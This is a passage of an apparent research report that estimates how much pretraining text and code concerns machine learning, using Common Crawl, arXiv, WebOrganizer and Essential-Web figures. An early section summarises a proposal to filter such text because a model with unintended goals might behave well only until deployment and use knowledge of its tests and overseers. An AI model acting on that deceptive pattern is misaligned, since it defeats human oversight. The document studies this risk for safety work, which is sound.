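# Estimating the share of machine learning content in web, arXiv and GitHub pretraining data

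## Pretraining data and the reasons for counting its machine learning content

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. A token is the unit the model reads, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Developers usually build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on far less data so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want.

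Pretraining corpora now contain trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to read or label by hand. Developers therefore collect and clean the text with software, and the finished corpus is not indexed by subject. The share about any given subject has to be estimated. This report deals with the share about machine learning, the field that produces the models.

### Where the text comes from

Most of the text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Common Crawl reported that its October 2026 crawl held 2.16 billion pages, or 371.19 TiB of uncompressed content (one TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 5.69 TiB of compressed plain text, only about 7% of the size of the compressed page archives (82.68 TiB). If the text unpacks to two and a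 half times its compressed size and a token takes up four bytes, which are both illustrative assumptions, one crawl would hold about 4 trillion tokens before any cleaning.

A crawl is a non-random sample of the web. For *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla study, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main engineer about how the crawler picks pages. The crawler scores each domain by how easily it can be reached through links from other domains, and takes more pages from higher-scoring domains. It never copies all of a large site, and some sites, including the New York Times and Facebook, block it. This bias matters less here because the aim is to estimate the share of machine learning text in pretraining data, not in the web at large.

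Repetition across crawls matters more. Of the 2.10 billion pages in the June 2026 crawl, 479 million had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, which leaves about 77% as return visits. Anyone who added up several crawls without removing duplicates would count the same neural network tutorial repeatedly.

Developers train on Common Crawl derivatives, which are datasets made by extracting the crawl's text, filtering it and removing duplicates. A widely used one, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 1% of the Common Crawl data and contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Because a derivative can leave out so much, its mix of topics may not resemble that of the raw crawl. A filter that favours clear explanatory prose will probably keep a larger share of pages about gradient descent than of product pages.

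Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 of them, or 64%, had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The number could be higher because some developers disclosed too little to tell. Common Crawl text also made up more than 80% of the tokens in the dataset used to train GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. These figures are dated, but they show why any estimate has to start with the web.

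Two other kinds of source hold less text but far more machine learning per token. The first is arXiv, a free online repository where scientists post papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and usually upload the source files used to typeset them. Anyone can download these files in bulk. They suit language models because they keep formulas as text, whereas PDFs often garble them. The second is public code datasets, whose makers copy repositories from GitHub, the main site for sharing software, then filter them, often by licence, and remove duplicates. Much of modern machine learning exists as open code, so these datasets contain working implementations of the methods that the papers describe.

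### Proposals to take machine learning text out

The bluntest proposal to remove this material is a personal blog post, *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (Beren, 2023). Beren worried that training might produce a model that has goals its developers did not intend and behaves well only until deployment. Such a model would need to know that it is in training, how the training algorithm works, how tests differ from real use, and what its overseers look for. Most of that knowledge comes from documents, so Beren proposed removing them. The crudest version would drop all the machine learning papers on arXiv, along with LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where people discuss how to make AI systems pursue intended goals. Beren guessed, without a count, that this would probably remove about 80% of the relevant material.

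Beren also responded to four objections. The first was that AI assistants for safety research need to have read safety research. Beren proposed pretraining without it, testing the model, and fine-tuning it on the missing papers only once it looks safe. The second was that machine learning papers may be unusually good training text that improves a model's general reasoning, as some evidence suggests code does. Beren doubted this for the forum posts, was less sure about arXiv, and would accept the loss. The third was that high-quality data is already running short. Beren replied that alignment material can only be a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens. The fourth was that a filter would let some material through and a very capable model could infer the rest. Beren agreed that this might be true but thought filtering was easy enough to be worth trying.

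One reader of the forum copy, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, thought that filtering out entire sites was too crude to do much good. The reader suggested having GPT-4 search the data for narrow topics, such as how developers will test AI systems for deception. Beren agreed that the filter could be much more targeted.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question, whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. It compared models of 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without text about AI. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of a pretraining set of 500 billion tokens. On test questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. When the team left all the text in and added synthetic stories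 of AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of the training tokens, the rate fell to 9%. This is a fairly strong argument against filtering if the main concern is a model's dispositions, but it is much less relevant to Beren's concern, which was what a model knows.

The 9.30% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of machine learning content. The blocklist also caught mentions of intelligent non-human characters from fiction, such as HAL 9000, while the filtered data kept basic knowledge about AI. The figure therefore includes a lot of unrelated text, and because it misses some machine learning content, it isn't a safe upper bound either.

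### Limiting AI research ability

A different worry is that models will speed up AI research itself. A note on international AI projects from Forethought, a research organisation, calls the ability to do AI research and development the most worrying capability. It argues that once AI can fully automate this work, progress could become too fast to manage and a small lead could become decisive. The note would therefore give an international project a monopoly on training runs that exceed a set amount of computation and also aim at automating machine learning research, chip design or other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. The note acknowledges that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one, and a reader doubted that anyone could draw a clear boundary around the prohibited ability.

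Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has already tried a restriction of this kind on a finished product. The system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes safeguards that limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier language model development, such as building pretraining pipelines. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who lack matching safeguards. Users objected, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised and decided to make the safeguards visible. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which suggests that frontier AI work is hard to distinguish from related work even one request at a time.

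Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, objected to this arrangement in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. He argued that if a lab has the best model and wants to slow self-improving AI, it should let everyone else use the model but keep it out of its own frontier research. In his view, doing the opposite advances the frontier and widens the imbalance of power. Howard himself does not want a slowdown and would rather open the technology up. His objection also applies to filtering training data, since a developer could sell a filtered model and keep an unfiltered one for internal use.

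Forethought would act through rules on training runs, and Anthropic acted on requests to a finished model. Neither proposes to cap research ability by withholding training text. That idea applies Beren's method to Forethought's target, and it is better to treat it as a possibility worth assessing for what it would require than as a detailed plan that already has supporters.

Evidence from biology and medicine suggests that filtering pretraining data could work. A filter that removed about 8–9% of a dataset left a model that resisted later training on up to 25,000 papers about biological threats, according to the University of Oxford. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens rather than whole documents slowed the largest models' learning of the unwanted domain 7,000-fold, measured in computation. Filtering may be less effective for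 AI research, because much of that work is ordinary programming, statistics and debugging experiments, which nobody proposes to filter out. A model with a search tool can also fetch papers that were not in its training data.

### What the share decides

The size of the machine learning share settles some of these disputes but not others. The worry about running out of data is almost entirely a matter of arithmetic. In a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens, a share of 0.5% is 19 billion tokens and a share of 5% is 190 billion. A developer could easily replace 19 billion tokens but would notice the loss of 190 billion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* makes the general point that filtering removes data while scaling trends require ever more of it, so the loss matters. But it would take a training experiment, rather than a count, to show whether machine learning papers improve general reasoning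 out of proportion to their number.

The share also decides how much unrelated text a filter destroys, and this is less obvious. Take a classifier with a recall of 90%, meaning that it finds nine tenths of the real machine learning text, and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one hundredth of everything else. Run it over the same 3.8 trillion tokens (the numbers are illustrative, and for simplicity both rates apply to tokens):

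| True share of machine learning text | Machine learning tokens removed | Other tokens removed | Part of the removed text that is machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 17 billion | 38 billion | 31% |
| 5% | 171 billion | 36 billion | 83% |

The classifier is the same in both rows, but when machine learning content is rare, more than two thirds of what it removes is something else. The material most likely to be removed by mistake comes from closely related fields such as statistics, signal processing and ordinary scientific programming. A developer who wants to remove less of this material when the machine learning share is 0.5% needs a much lower false positive rate, which usually means more labelled examples and a lower recall.

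Labelling also takes more work when machine learning documents are rare. If one document in 200 is about machine learning, a person would have to read about 40,000 random documents to collect 200 examples. If the share is one in 20, they would have to read about 4,000. Even at the lower share of 0.5%, a developer who wanted to give every true hit in the October 2026 crawl a careful second look would have about 11 million pages to review.

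### The question, and how to answer it

This report estimates how many tokens in a modern pretraining corpus come from text that discusses machine learning and how many come from code that implements it. These need separate counts because a filter that removes every paper on an architecture still leaves the architecture in the corpus if a thousand repositories contain code for it. The unit should be tokens because models train on tokens and documents vary greatly in length. One arXiv paper can contain more tokens than dozens of short web pages.

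The developers of the leading models could use their own records to work out how much of their pretraining data is about machine learning, but they don't publish this figure. Baack found that OpenAI gave no information about the training data of GPT-4, nor Meta about that of Llama 2. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* points out that even developers who say they filter pretraining data for safety do not describe their methods or how much they remove. Outsiders therefore have to use open corpora, which anyone can download and sample, as substitutes for the closed ones. This is reasonable for web text because many developers have drawn on the same archive. It is less reasonable for data that a company has licensed, crawled for itself or generated with another model, and outsiders can't tell how much of the training data that is.

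The estimate itself goes as follows. Fix a definition of machine learning content. For the web, draw random documents from an open derivative, label them, and correct for the labeller's mistakes. For arXiv, count papers by subject category and convert papers to tokens. For code, count the files or repositories that implement machine learning. Adjust each figure for the date of the data, because the field has grown quickly. Then multiply each source's share by its mixing weight, the fraction of training tokens that a developer draws from that source, and add up the products:

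share of the whole mix = (web weight × web share) + (arXiv weight × arXiv share) + (code weight × code share)

Any further source, such as books, adds a term of the same form. Disclosed training mixes supply the weights.

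## Deciding what counts as machine learning content

The phrase "neural network" can appear in a proof that a training algorithm converges, a hospital's study of lung scans, or a newspaper column about chatbots. Anyone who wants to limit a model's ability to do AI research will care a lot about the proof and hardly at all about the column, so a single count of pages that mention neural networks is of little use to them.

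The material can be sorted into three classes. Research-level ML content is text or code about how to design, train, evaluate or speed up models. Applied ML content, such as a medical imaging study or a tutorial on calling a library, is about using machine learning for some other purpose. General AI talk is news, opinion and product pages that mention AI without technical content. Text that fits none of these classes is not counted.

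For a developer who wants to cap a model's AI research ability, the research-level class is the relevant one. That developer would probably keep applied content, because customers want a model that can help them predict next month's sales. The two classes overlap, since learning to train an image classifier also teaches something about training in general. General AI talk matters more to a developer worried about a model's dispositions. It includes the stories of well-behaved AI systems that Tice and colleagues added to their training data. Beren's proposal covers content from more than one class. A forum post on how to test models for deception is research-level even if it contains no mathematics, because it is about evaluation, whereas a post that only argues that AI will end badly is general AI talk.

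Keyword counts on the web probably catch mostly general talk about AI. "Artificial intelligence" appears in press releases, share tips and toothbrush adverts, while code that makes a model run faster on a graphics chip may never use the phrase. A keyword count can therefore greatly overestimate the amount of content relevant to research ability and still miss some of the most important material.

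### Definitions from bibliometrics

Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, have worked on this problem for years, though mostly for AI as a whole. The easiest method is a keyword list. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, compiled one in 2019 and 2020 with 104 English and 35 Chinese terms. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) reproduce it in full in *Identifying AI Research*. The list includes "image processing" and "hierarchical model", which appear in many papers outside machine learning, but not "transformer" or "language model". Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) warned that the right keywords change over time, so a query that experts tune to find AI papers from 2019 may work poorly on papers from 2010.

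The length and breadth of the list matter too. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) began with 364 terms, dropped the overly generic ones, and used the remaining 203 to search Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database of abstracts. The search returned 5,193,154 papers published since 2000. "Image processing" was among the terms kept, and it matched 579,306 of those papers. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes AI statistics, also has a series from Scopus. According to its note *Elsevier (Scopus) data*, that series uses core terms such as "back-propagation neural network" and contains a little over 600,000 papers. The choice of terms must explain a good part of this roughly eightfold gap, but not all of it, because the two searches cover different years.

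Even a fixed list of terms gives different results depending on which text is searched. *When AI Classifies* (2026) applied the same AI terms to five layers of metadata. One layer consists of keywords that software generates from each paper's references, so a paper can count as AI because of what it cites.

Using subject categories avoids the need for a list. For its main series, the OECD counts a paper if OpenAlex, an open database of publications, has tagged it with a field under "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". A computer vision paper without such a tag doesn't count. The OECD's methodological note, *OpenAlex*, says the results are likely to be conservative. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) adopted the same rule because it is precise, but acknowledged that a broader rule would include more applied work.

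Software assigns these tags, and it makes mistakes. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall but varies across disciplines* (2024) reports that OpenAlex's newer system, which picks one of 4,516 topics, gets its first choice right for 72% of papers when it has complete information. Only about half of the papers have a usable abstract. A single main topic can also leave out half of what a paper is about. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, describes an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China whose topics include nothing about law. The topics assigned to a study that applies a neural network to X-rays could similarly omit its method.

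Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its papers from OpenAlex but uses its own classifier, which matches titles and abstracts to a map of 15,000 computer science topics. It covers only English-language computer science. By this definition, about 258,000 papers in 2024 were AI papers, or 40.9% of all computer science publications in the database. About 196,000 of them were labeled "machine learning", which works out to 76%. Even a good count of AI papers would therefore differ from a count of machine learning papers, although some of the remaining quarter, such as papers on computer vision, surely use machine learning too.

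CSET now prefers a third method, a classifier trained on arXiv labels. Authors who post a paper to arXiv choose its subject categories, and volunteer moderators check them. CSET treated papers in six categories (artificial intelligence, language, vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics) as AI and all other arXiv papers as not AI, then trained a language model to tell them apart by title and abstract. This lets the definition change with the field, since new papers arrive with new labels. But someone still has to choose the categories. Unlike CSET, *GIANTS* (2026) keeps language, vision and robotics separate from "ML/AI".

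### How far the counts differ

Schoeberl and colleagues ran four methods over the same 72.6 million publications, all from 2010 or later. Their subject-category method, "fields of study", compares a paper's text with Wikipedia-based descriptions of each field. Their fourth method groups papers by citation links and counts every paper in a group as AI if most of the group appears to be about AI. The shares of the corpus below are calculated, and the other figures are as measured.

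| Method | Papers found | Share of the corpus | Recall on AI conference papers | Precision on arXiv papers | Recall on arXiv papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 3.4% | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 3.7% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 3.7% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Citation groups | 1.73 million | 2.4% | 76% | 89% | 72% |

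(Precision is the fraction of the papers a method flags that really are AI, judged here by arXiv's labels.)

The totals look fairly close, but the methods often pick different papers. Together, the four methods flagged about 5 million papers, or 6.9% of the corpus, but they all agreed on only about 595,000, or 0.8%. Fields of study and the arXiv classifier gave almost identical totals, yet the classifier rejected about 1.2 million (44%) of the papers that fields of study had found. Errors like these may partly cancel in an estimate of the share, but they don't cancel when someone uses a method to remove the papers.

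CSET had found much the same three years earlier. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) compared a keyword search (1.08 million papers), Elsevier's mixture of keywords and machine learning (1.42 million) and an earlier arXiv-trained classifier (1.73 million). All three methods agreed on 18.8% of the papers. The OECD's set at the time had 2.69 million papers, of which 32% met CSET's definition.

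The arXiv classifier has the best scores in the table, but the tests favour it. The arXiv test uses the kind of label it was trained on, and its training data included many of the conference papers. The conference test also measures only recall, so a classifier that labelled every paper as AI would score 100%. Some of the arXiv classifier's apparent misses look correct. One was a measurement study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, that appeared at a web conference.

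*AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT models to label a sample of OpenAlex papers, then trained a new classifier on those labels. It found 82% of papers from the same 13 conferences, against 73% for an arXiv-trained classifier and 48% for one trained on OpenAlex's own tags. The selection of papers was different, so these scores don't match the table. A plausible reason the arXiv-trained classifier found fewer is that its non-AI examples were all science and mathematics papers, while the GPT-labelled sample covered every field. The arXiv training data also contained no recipes or chatbot reviews, so the 89% precision may not carry over to web pages.

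The GPT-labelled sample also gives a direct estimate of the AI share. The models marked 1,840 of 76,370 papers as AI, or 2.4%, which matches the lowest figure in the table.

None of these counts separates research-level from applied work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) comes closest, because its target, papers that adopt AI as a research method, is close to the applied class. It searches by keyword and then uses a language model to discard false positives. A count of web text would also need to separate research-level from applied work.

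### Labelling borderline items

The labelling rule is to ask what a reader would learn from the text about models themselves, and to ignore both its vocabulary and where it appeared. Here is how the rule applies to eight awkward items:

| Item | Label | What would change the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's numbers in training, converges | Research-level | Outside, if it concerns optimisation in general |
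| GPU kernel (a small program for a graphics chip) that speeds up a neural network | Research-level | Outside, if it serves a weather simulation |
| Statistics lecture on regression and significance tests | Outside | Research-level, if it turns to how trained models generalise |
| Tutorial on classifying photos with PyTorch, a library for building neural networks | Applied | Research-level, if it explains how to train a large model across many chips |
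| Radiology paper that uses a neural network | Applied | Research-level, if the main contribution is a new network design |
| Chatbot review | General AI talk | Research-level, if it reports a systematic evaluation |
| Data-loading script for a photo classifier | Applied | Research-level, if it prepares a pretraining corpus |
| Model card, a document that describes a released model's training and test results | Research-level | Applied, if it only explains how to download and call the model |

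The optimiser proof is a source of disagreement. CSET's classifier rejected a 2018 paper on distributed optimisation from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Under the rule above, the paper counts if it connects its algorithm to training models, but a labeller who sees only the title can't tell whether it does.

arXiv categories can't simply stand in for the research-level class, because a count by category includes applied work along with research on models. Turrisi (2023), in *Beyond original Research Articles Categorization via NLP*, gives the example of two articles on brain cancer, one using AI and the other statistics. arXiv would file the first under computer science and the second under statistics, although both are about the same disease.

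Data-loading scripts are probably the hardest of the eight to label. The same forty lines could load data for a pretraining run or for a student's flower classifier. The labeller should see the repository's name and description as well as the file, and should still expect to mislabel some scripts.

Written guidance on borderline cases can improve labelling accuracy. When Toney-Wails and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo that some papers might be in technical fields but not exactly in AI, and asked it to choose "AI" only when confident, its accuracy rose from 78% to 92%. Telling it that it was an expert instead of an ordinary reader barely changed its accuracy. But asking it to choose "AI" only when confident also excludes doubtful items, which would lower an estimate of the share. It is safer to have labellers mark doubtful items separately and report the total with and without them.

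Labellers should also give closely related fields their own label. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes experiments that aimed to remove medicine but preserve biology, and that measured the damage to biology separately. Statistics and general optimisation relate to machine learning much as biology relates to medicine. If labellers mark them separately, a developer can later estimate how much of that material a filter would probably remove.

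### Documents, passages or tokens

Suppose a 4,000-token page on the history of computing contains one 200-token paragraph on how neural networks learn. Labeling the whole page as machine learning because of that paragraph adds 4,000 tokens to the count. Labeling the page by the topic of most of its text adds none. Labeling each paragraph separately adds 200, the actual amount of machine learning text.

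Short stretches like this can affect what a model learns. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. In the paper's own experiments, filtering tokens could reduce medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, with less harm to knowledge of biology. For the largest models, removing whole documents slowed the learning of medicine about 30-fold, far less than removing tokens did.

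That is a good argument for filtering by token, but a weaker one for labelling by token when the aim is only to estimate a share. The subject of a single token such as "loss" is unclear without the surrounding text, and human labellers would be very slow. For web pages, a sensible compromise is to label passages of a few hundred tokens by their main subject, then add up the tokens. For arXiv, the whole paper is usually a suitable unit because arXiv categories apply to whole papers. For code, the natural unit is the file.

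Whatever the unit of labelling, the token share can differ greatly from the document share. Take an invented corpus of 1,000 documents:

| Class | Documents | Average length in tokens | Document share | Token share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research-level ML content | 5 | 12,000 | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Applied ML content | 15 | 2,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| General AI talk | 40 | 500 | 4.0% | 1.9% |
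| Everything else | 940 | 1,000 | 94.0% | 89.5% |

By documents, general AI talk is eight times as common as research-level content. By tokens, research-level content is three times as common as general AI talk. The conversion is simple:

token share = document share × (average length of documents in the class ÷ average length of all documents)

The average document here has 1,050 tokens, so for research-level content the sum is 0.5% × 12,000 ÷ 1,050, or 5.7%.

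Now suppose that 94 of the 940 other documents each contain a 100-token paragraph on machine learning. The three classes together made up 10.5% of the tokens before. Adding only the paragraphs raises this share to 11.4%, while adding the 94 documents in full raises it to 19.4%. The difference comes entirely from the counting rule, so a published share is hard to use unless its source gives the rule. Converting a share of documents to a share of tokens also requires the average document lengths.

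## Reading limits from published topic breakdowns of web data

Two research groups have sorted very large amounts of web text by subject and released the labels. Neither has published a figure for machine learning, but adding up the known sizes of the categories that could contain it gives a rough upper limit on its share.

### How WebOrganizer labels pages

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) describe WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as "tutorial" or "news article". They ran it on 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, filtered and deduplicated from a raw pool of 1.64 trillion. None of the 24 topics is AI or machine learning.

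Running a large language model over that much text would cost too much, so they used a large model to train a small one. They gave 100,000 pages to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and asked it to pick the topic that best described each page. They shuffled the list of topics every time, because the order of the options can bias a model's choice, and recorded the probability the model gave to every topic. They then took a classifier with 140 million parameters, already trained on a million labels from a cheaper model, and trained it to reproduce those probabilities. They held back 20,000 pages for validation and testing, and used the finished classifier to label the whole corpus.

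The lack of an AI topic is weak evidence that the corpus didn't contain much AI text. Wettig and colleagues wanted every topic to have a reasonable presence in the corpus, so they merged the rarer ones, including mathematics, which they put in "Science & Technology". The smallest topic they kept, "Adult", makes up 1.1% of the corpus. If machine learning had made up several percent, they would probably have noticed. But they took many of their themes from existing web directories, so the omission may just reflect how those directories divide up the web.

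### A ceiling of about 9%

Three of the topics could hold most of the machine learning text. "Science & Technology", which includes mathematics, statistics and engineering, makes up 4.1% of the corpus. Wettig and colleagues mention that their own paper, a typical piece of research-level ML content, would belong there. "Software Development" covers algorithms and coding, so it should include most PyTorch tutorials. Its share is about 2.2%, calculated from their report that one quality filter increases it 2.2-fold to 4.8%. "Software", which covers using programs and the internet, makes up 2.7% and would include guides to chatbots.

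The three topics total 9.0% (derived). They also cover chemistry, bridge-building, web development and printer advice, so the true share of machine learning must be far lower. A share of 5%, the higher of the two values in the earlier filtering example, would mean that more than half of the text in the three topics was about machine learning, which is hard to believe. A share of 0.5% would mean about one token in 18 was, which seems quite possible. This ceiling can't be used to tell whether the right number is 0.2% or 2%.

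The 9% is also not a strict upper bound, since some machine learning text belongs to other topics:

- Medicine goes under "Health" (6.5%), so a study that uses a neural network to read X-rays probably does too.
- "Literature" (4.9%) includes linguistics and philosophy. Some work on language processing could end up there, along with essays about machine minds.
- "Education & Jobs" (5.5%) includes training, certification and academia. Pages that teach a subject are supposed to go under that subject, but a course listing or a job advert for a machine learning engineer might not.
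- "Hardware" (2.1%) would get articles about graphics chips. Adding it to the other three topics raises the ceiling to about 11%.

Most of this is applied ML content or general discussion of AI, so the upper limit is more reliable for research-level content. The count also misses machine learning passages in pages about something else, because each page is labeled only with its most prominent topic.

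The 9% figure mostly describes the web before ChatGPT, because the raw pool comes from DCLM, whose crawls run from 2013 to 2022. The figure also probably includes some GitHub pages, because Wettig and colleagues skipped a filter meant to remove sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub, which developers often add separately. Anyone who adds a code dataset on top therefore risks counting those pages twice.

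The format labels give a separate limit for research papers. "Academic Writing", which covers papers, abstracts, theses and literature reviews on every subject, makes up 2.7% of the corpus. In the CSET counts described earlier, AI accounts for 2.4% to 6.9% of publications. If academic writing on the web had the same mix, AI papers would make up 0.06% to 0.19% of the corpus. This is only an illustration, and it may be too low because AI researchers put more of their papers online for free than researchers in many other fields do.

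### What quality filters do to the ceiling

Wettig and colleagues also measured how much two widely used quality filters change the mix of topics. The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small classifier that predicts a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. The DCLM filter, which produced the DCLM-Baseline dataset, selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. For each filter, they kept the top-scoring pages up to a total of 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or 15%.

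| Topic | Before filtering | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Software | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Software Development | 2.2% (derived) | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Total (derived) | 9.0% | 21.4% | 15.5% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 58% of the Science & Technology text and the DCLM filter about 31%, compared with 15% of the corpus as a whole. The share of academic writing rose from 2.7% to 9.7% with FineWeb-Edu and 4.9% with DCLM, while the share of product pages fell from 11.5% to 4.1% and 2.8%, respectively. These figures seem to support the earlier guess that such filters favour explanations of gradient descent over product pages, at least for the broad categories.

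Suppose machine learning makes up 0.5% of the unfiltered text. If it gains as much as Science & Technology, it will make up 1.9% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 1.0% after the DCLM filter. There is also a hard limit. A filter that keeps 15% of the tokens cannot multiply any subject's share by more than 6.7, even if it keeps every token on that subject, so 0.5% could become 3.3% at most. (The 0.5% is illustrative, but the limit is arithmetic.)

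It is unclear whether machine learning gains as much as the topic that contains it, because a filter also selects pages within each topic. Wettig and colleagues tested how much this selection matters by training models on data with the same mix of topics and formats as the filtered data, but with pages drawn at random within each category. This recovered 84% of the filter's average benchmark improvement for FineWeb-Edu, but only 35% for DCLM. The choice of individual pages evidently matters a lot for the DCLM filter, and a topic's overall gain is a poor guide to what happens to one subject within it.

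Developers can also change the topic mix on purpose. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different topic mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for two benchmarks. For MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the recommended mixture was 26.3% Science & Technology, and the three candidate topics together made up 30.5%. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the three topics made up only 7.7%. Two developers starting from the same crawl could therefore have upper limits on the machine learning share that differ by a factor of four. Any estimate of the web share has to specify the dataset, including its filter and any rebalancing.

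### Library codes in Essential-Web

Library classifications divide knowledge much more finely than 24 topics do. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust et al., 2025) applied one to 23.6 billion English documents, about 24 trillion tokens, from 101 Common Crawl crawls. Its codes come from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey Decimal system. Each digit narrows the subject: 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. A document can have a second code if it fits two subjects.

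The method is much like WebOrganizer's. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct labelled 104.6 million random documents, and Hojel and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters to imitate it. The smaller model, which was 50 times faster, then labelled the full dataset.

In the sample that Qwen labelled, 7.5% of documents fall under codes 004 and 005 (computer science and software) and 0.5% under mathematics. The small model gave almost the same figures, 7.6% and 0.5%, on a fresh sample of 102.6 million documents. WebOrganizer's two software topics have a lower total, 4.9%, but the comparison is loose because the categories differ and the Essential-Web figures count documents.

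Hojel and colleagues also released figures showing that technical text can make up a larger share of tokens than of documents. The average document in Essential-Web has about 1,000 tokens. One subset, which they selected for computing or mathematics, for reasoning and for a good score on the DCLM filter, has 274 million documents and 564 billion tokens, or about 2,100 tokens per document. A stricter set of programming pages averages about 3,400 tokens. If machine learning pages are similar in length, a document share of 0.5% would mean a token share between 1.0% and 1.7%. Both subsets favour substantial pages, so the ratio of token share to document share is probably lower for ordinary machine learning pages.

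A dataset built by Hojel and colleagues provides a second check on quality filters. It contains about a billion documents on science, engineering, medicine and computing, selected for suitable page types and some evidence of reasoning. About 34% of these documents passed the DCLM filter at the threshold used for DCLM-Baseline, which keeps the top 10% of that dataset's own pool. The pools differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that filtering raises the share of well-written technical pages about three-fold. In WebOrganizer, the shares of the two technical topics rose only about two-fold. Research-level ML content is mostly careful technical writing, so its share could easily rise more than that of its topic as a whole.

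### The missing count for artificial intelligence

The 7.5% can't be treated as a ceiling on machine learning, because Dewey puts artificial intelligence at 006.3 and machine learning at 006.31, outside both 004 and 005. The Free Decimal Correspondence aims to be compatible with Dewey, so it probably puts AI under 006 too. There doesn't appear to be a published count for 006.

Hojel and colleagues checked their codes against 30 computing websites, including GitHub and Stack Overflow, and found that 96.5% of the pages had code 004 or 005. At most 3.5% of the pages can therefore have had 006 without 004 or 005. This is limited evidence that either machine learning was a small part of these sites or Qwen labeled much of it as software. In the second case, counting only 006 would miss much of the machine learning content.

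Anyone with some programming experience could get the missing count. The dataset card, Essential AI's *Essential-Web*, gives the location of each document's main subject code (`eai_taxonomy.free_decimal_correspondence.primary.code`) and its word count (`quality_signals.red_pajama_v2.rps_doc_word_count`). With those two fields loaded into a table as `code` and `words`, the query is short:

```sql
SELECT 1.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN code LIKE '006.3%' THEN words ELSE 0 END)
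           / SUM(words)
FROM sample;
```

The result is the fraction of all words that are in documents about AI, which is a good proxy for the token share. Rerunning the query with the second subject code included, and then for all of 006, would show how much the result depends on the choice of rule.

The query doesn't need all 24 trillion tokens; a million random documents would be enough. If 0.5% of them were about AI, the query would find about 5,000, with a typical sampling error of about 70. When the Hugging Face user KnutJaegersberg asked for a small random sample, Essential AI replied that it planned one of a trillion tokens, divided by the first two digits of the subject code. It later described its samples as random draws spread roughly evenly over the crawls. Amazon's cloud also has a public copy of the dataset, under Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0*.

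The answer would still mix all three classes from the previous section, since a chatbot review could have the same code as a paper on training methods. The dataset's other labels help to separate them. News articles and product pages are mostly general AI talk, while academic papers, documentation and tutorials are mostly research-level or applied. A label for education level also marks pages that need graduate training. None of these labels distinguishes a paper that improves a network from one that uses a network to count whales, so someone would have to read a sample to tell them apart.

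Code 006.3 would also miss some relevant text. Dewey puts statistics with mathematics and robotics with engineering, and a tutorial on a machine learning library could easily go under programming. Hojel and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they applied their labels to FineMath 3+, which another team had built with a purpose-made mathematics classifier. Only 61.9% of its documents had mathematics as their first or second code. Much of the rest was physics or economics. The results of a purpose-made machine learning classifier would probably differ from code 006.3 to a similar extent.

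The meaning of a code needs checking, because the published filters use 005.3 for systems programming in one place and 005.4 in another. Reading fifty random documents with code 006.3 before trusting the total would take an hour or two.

### How reliable the labels are

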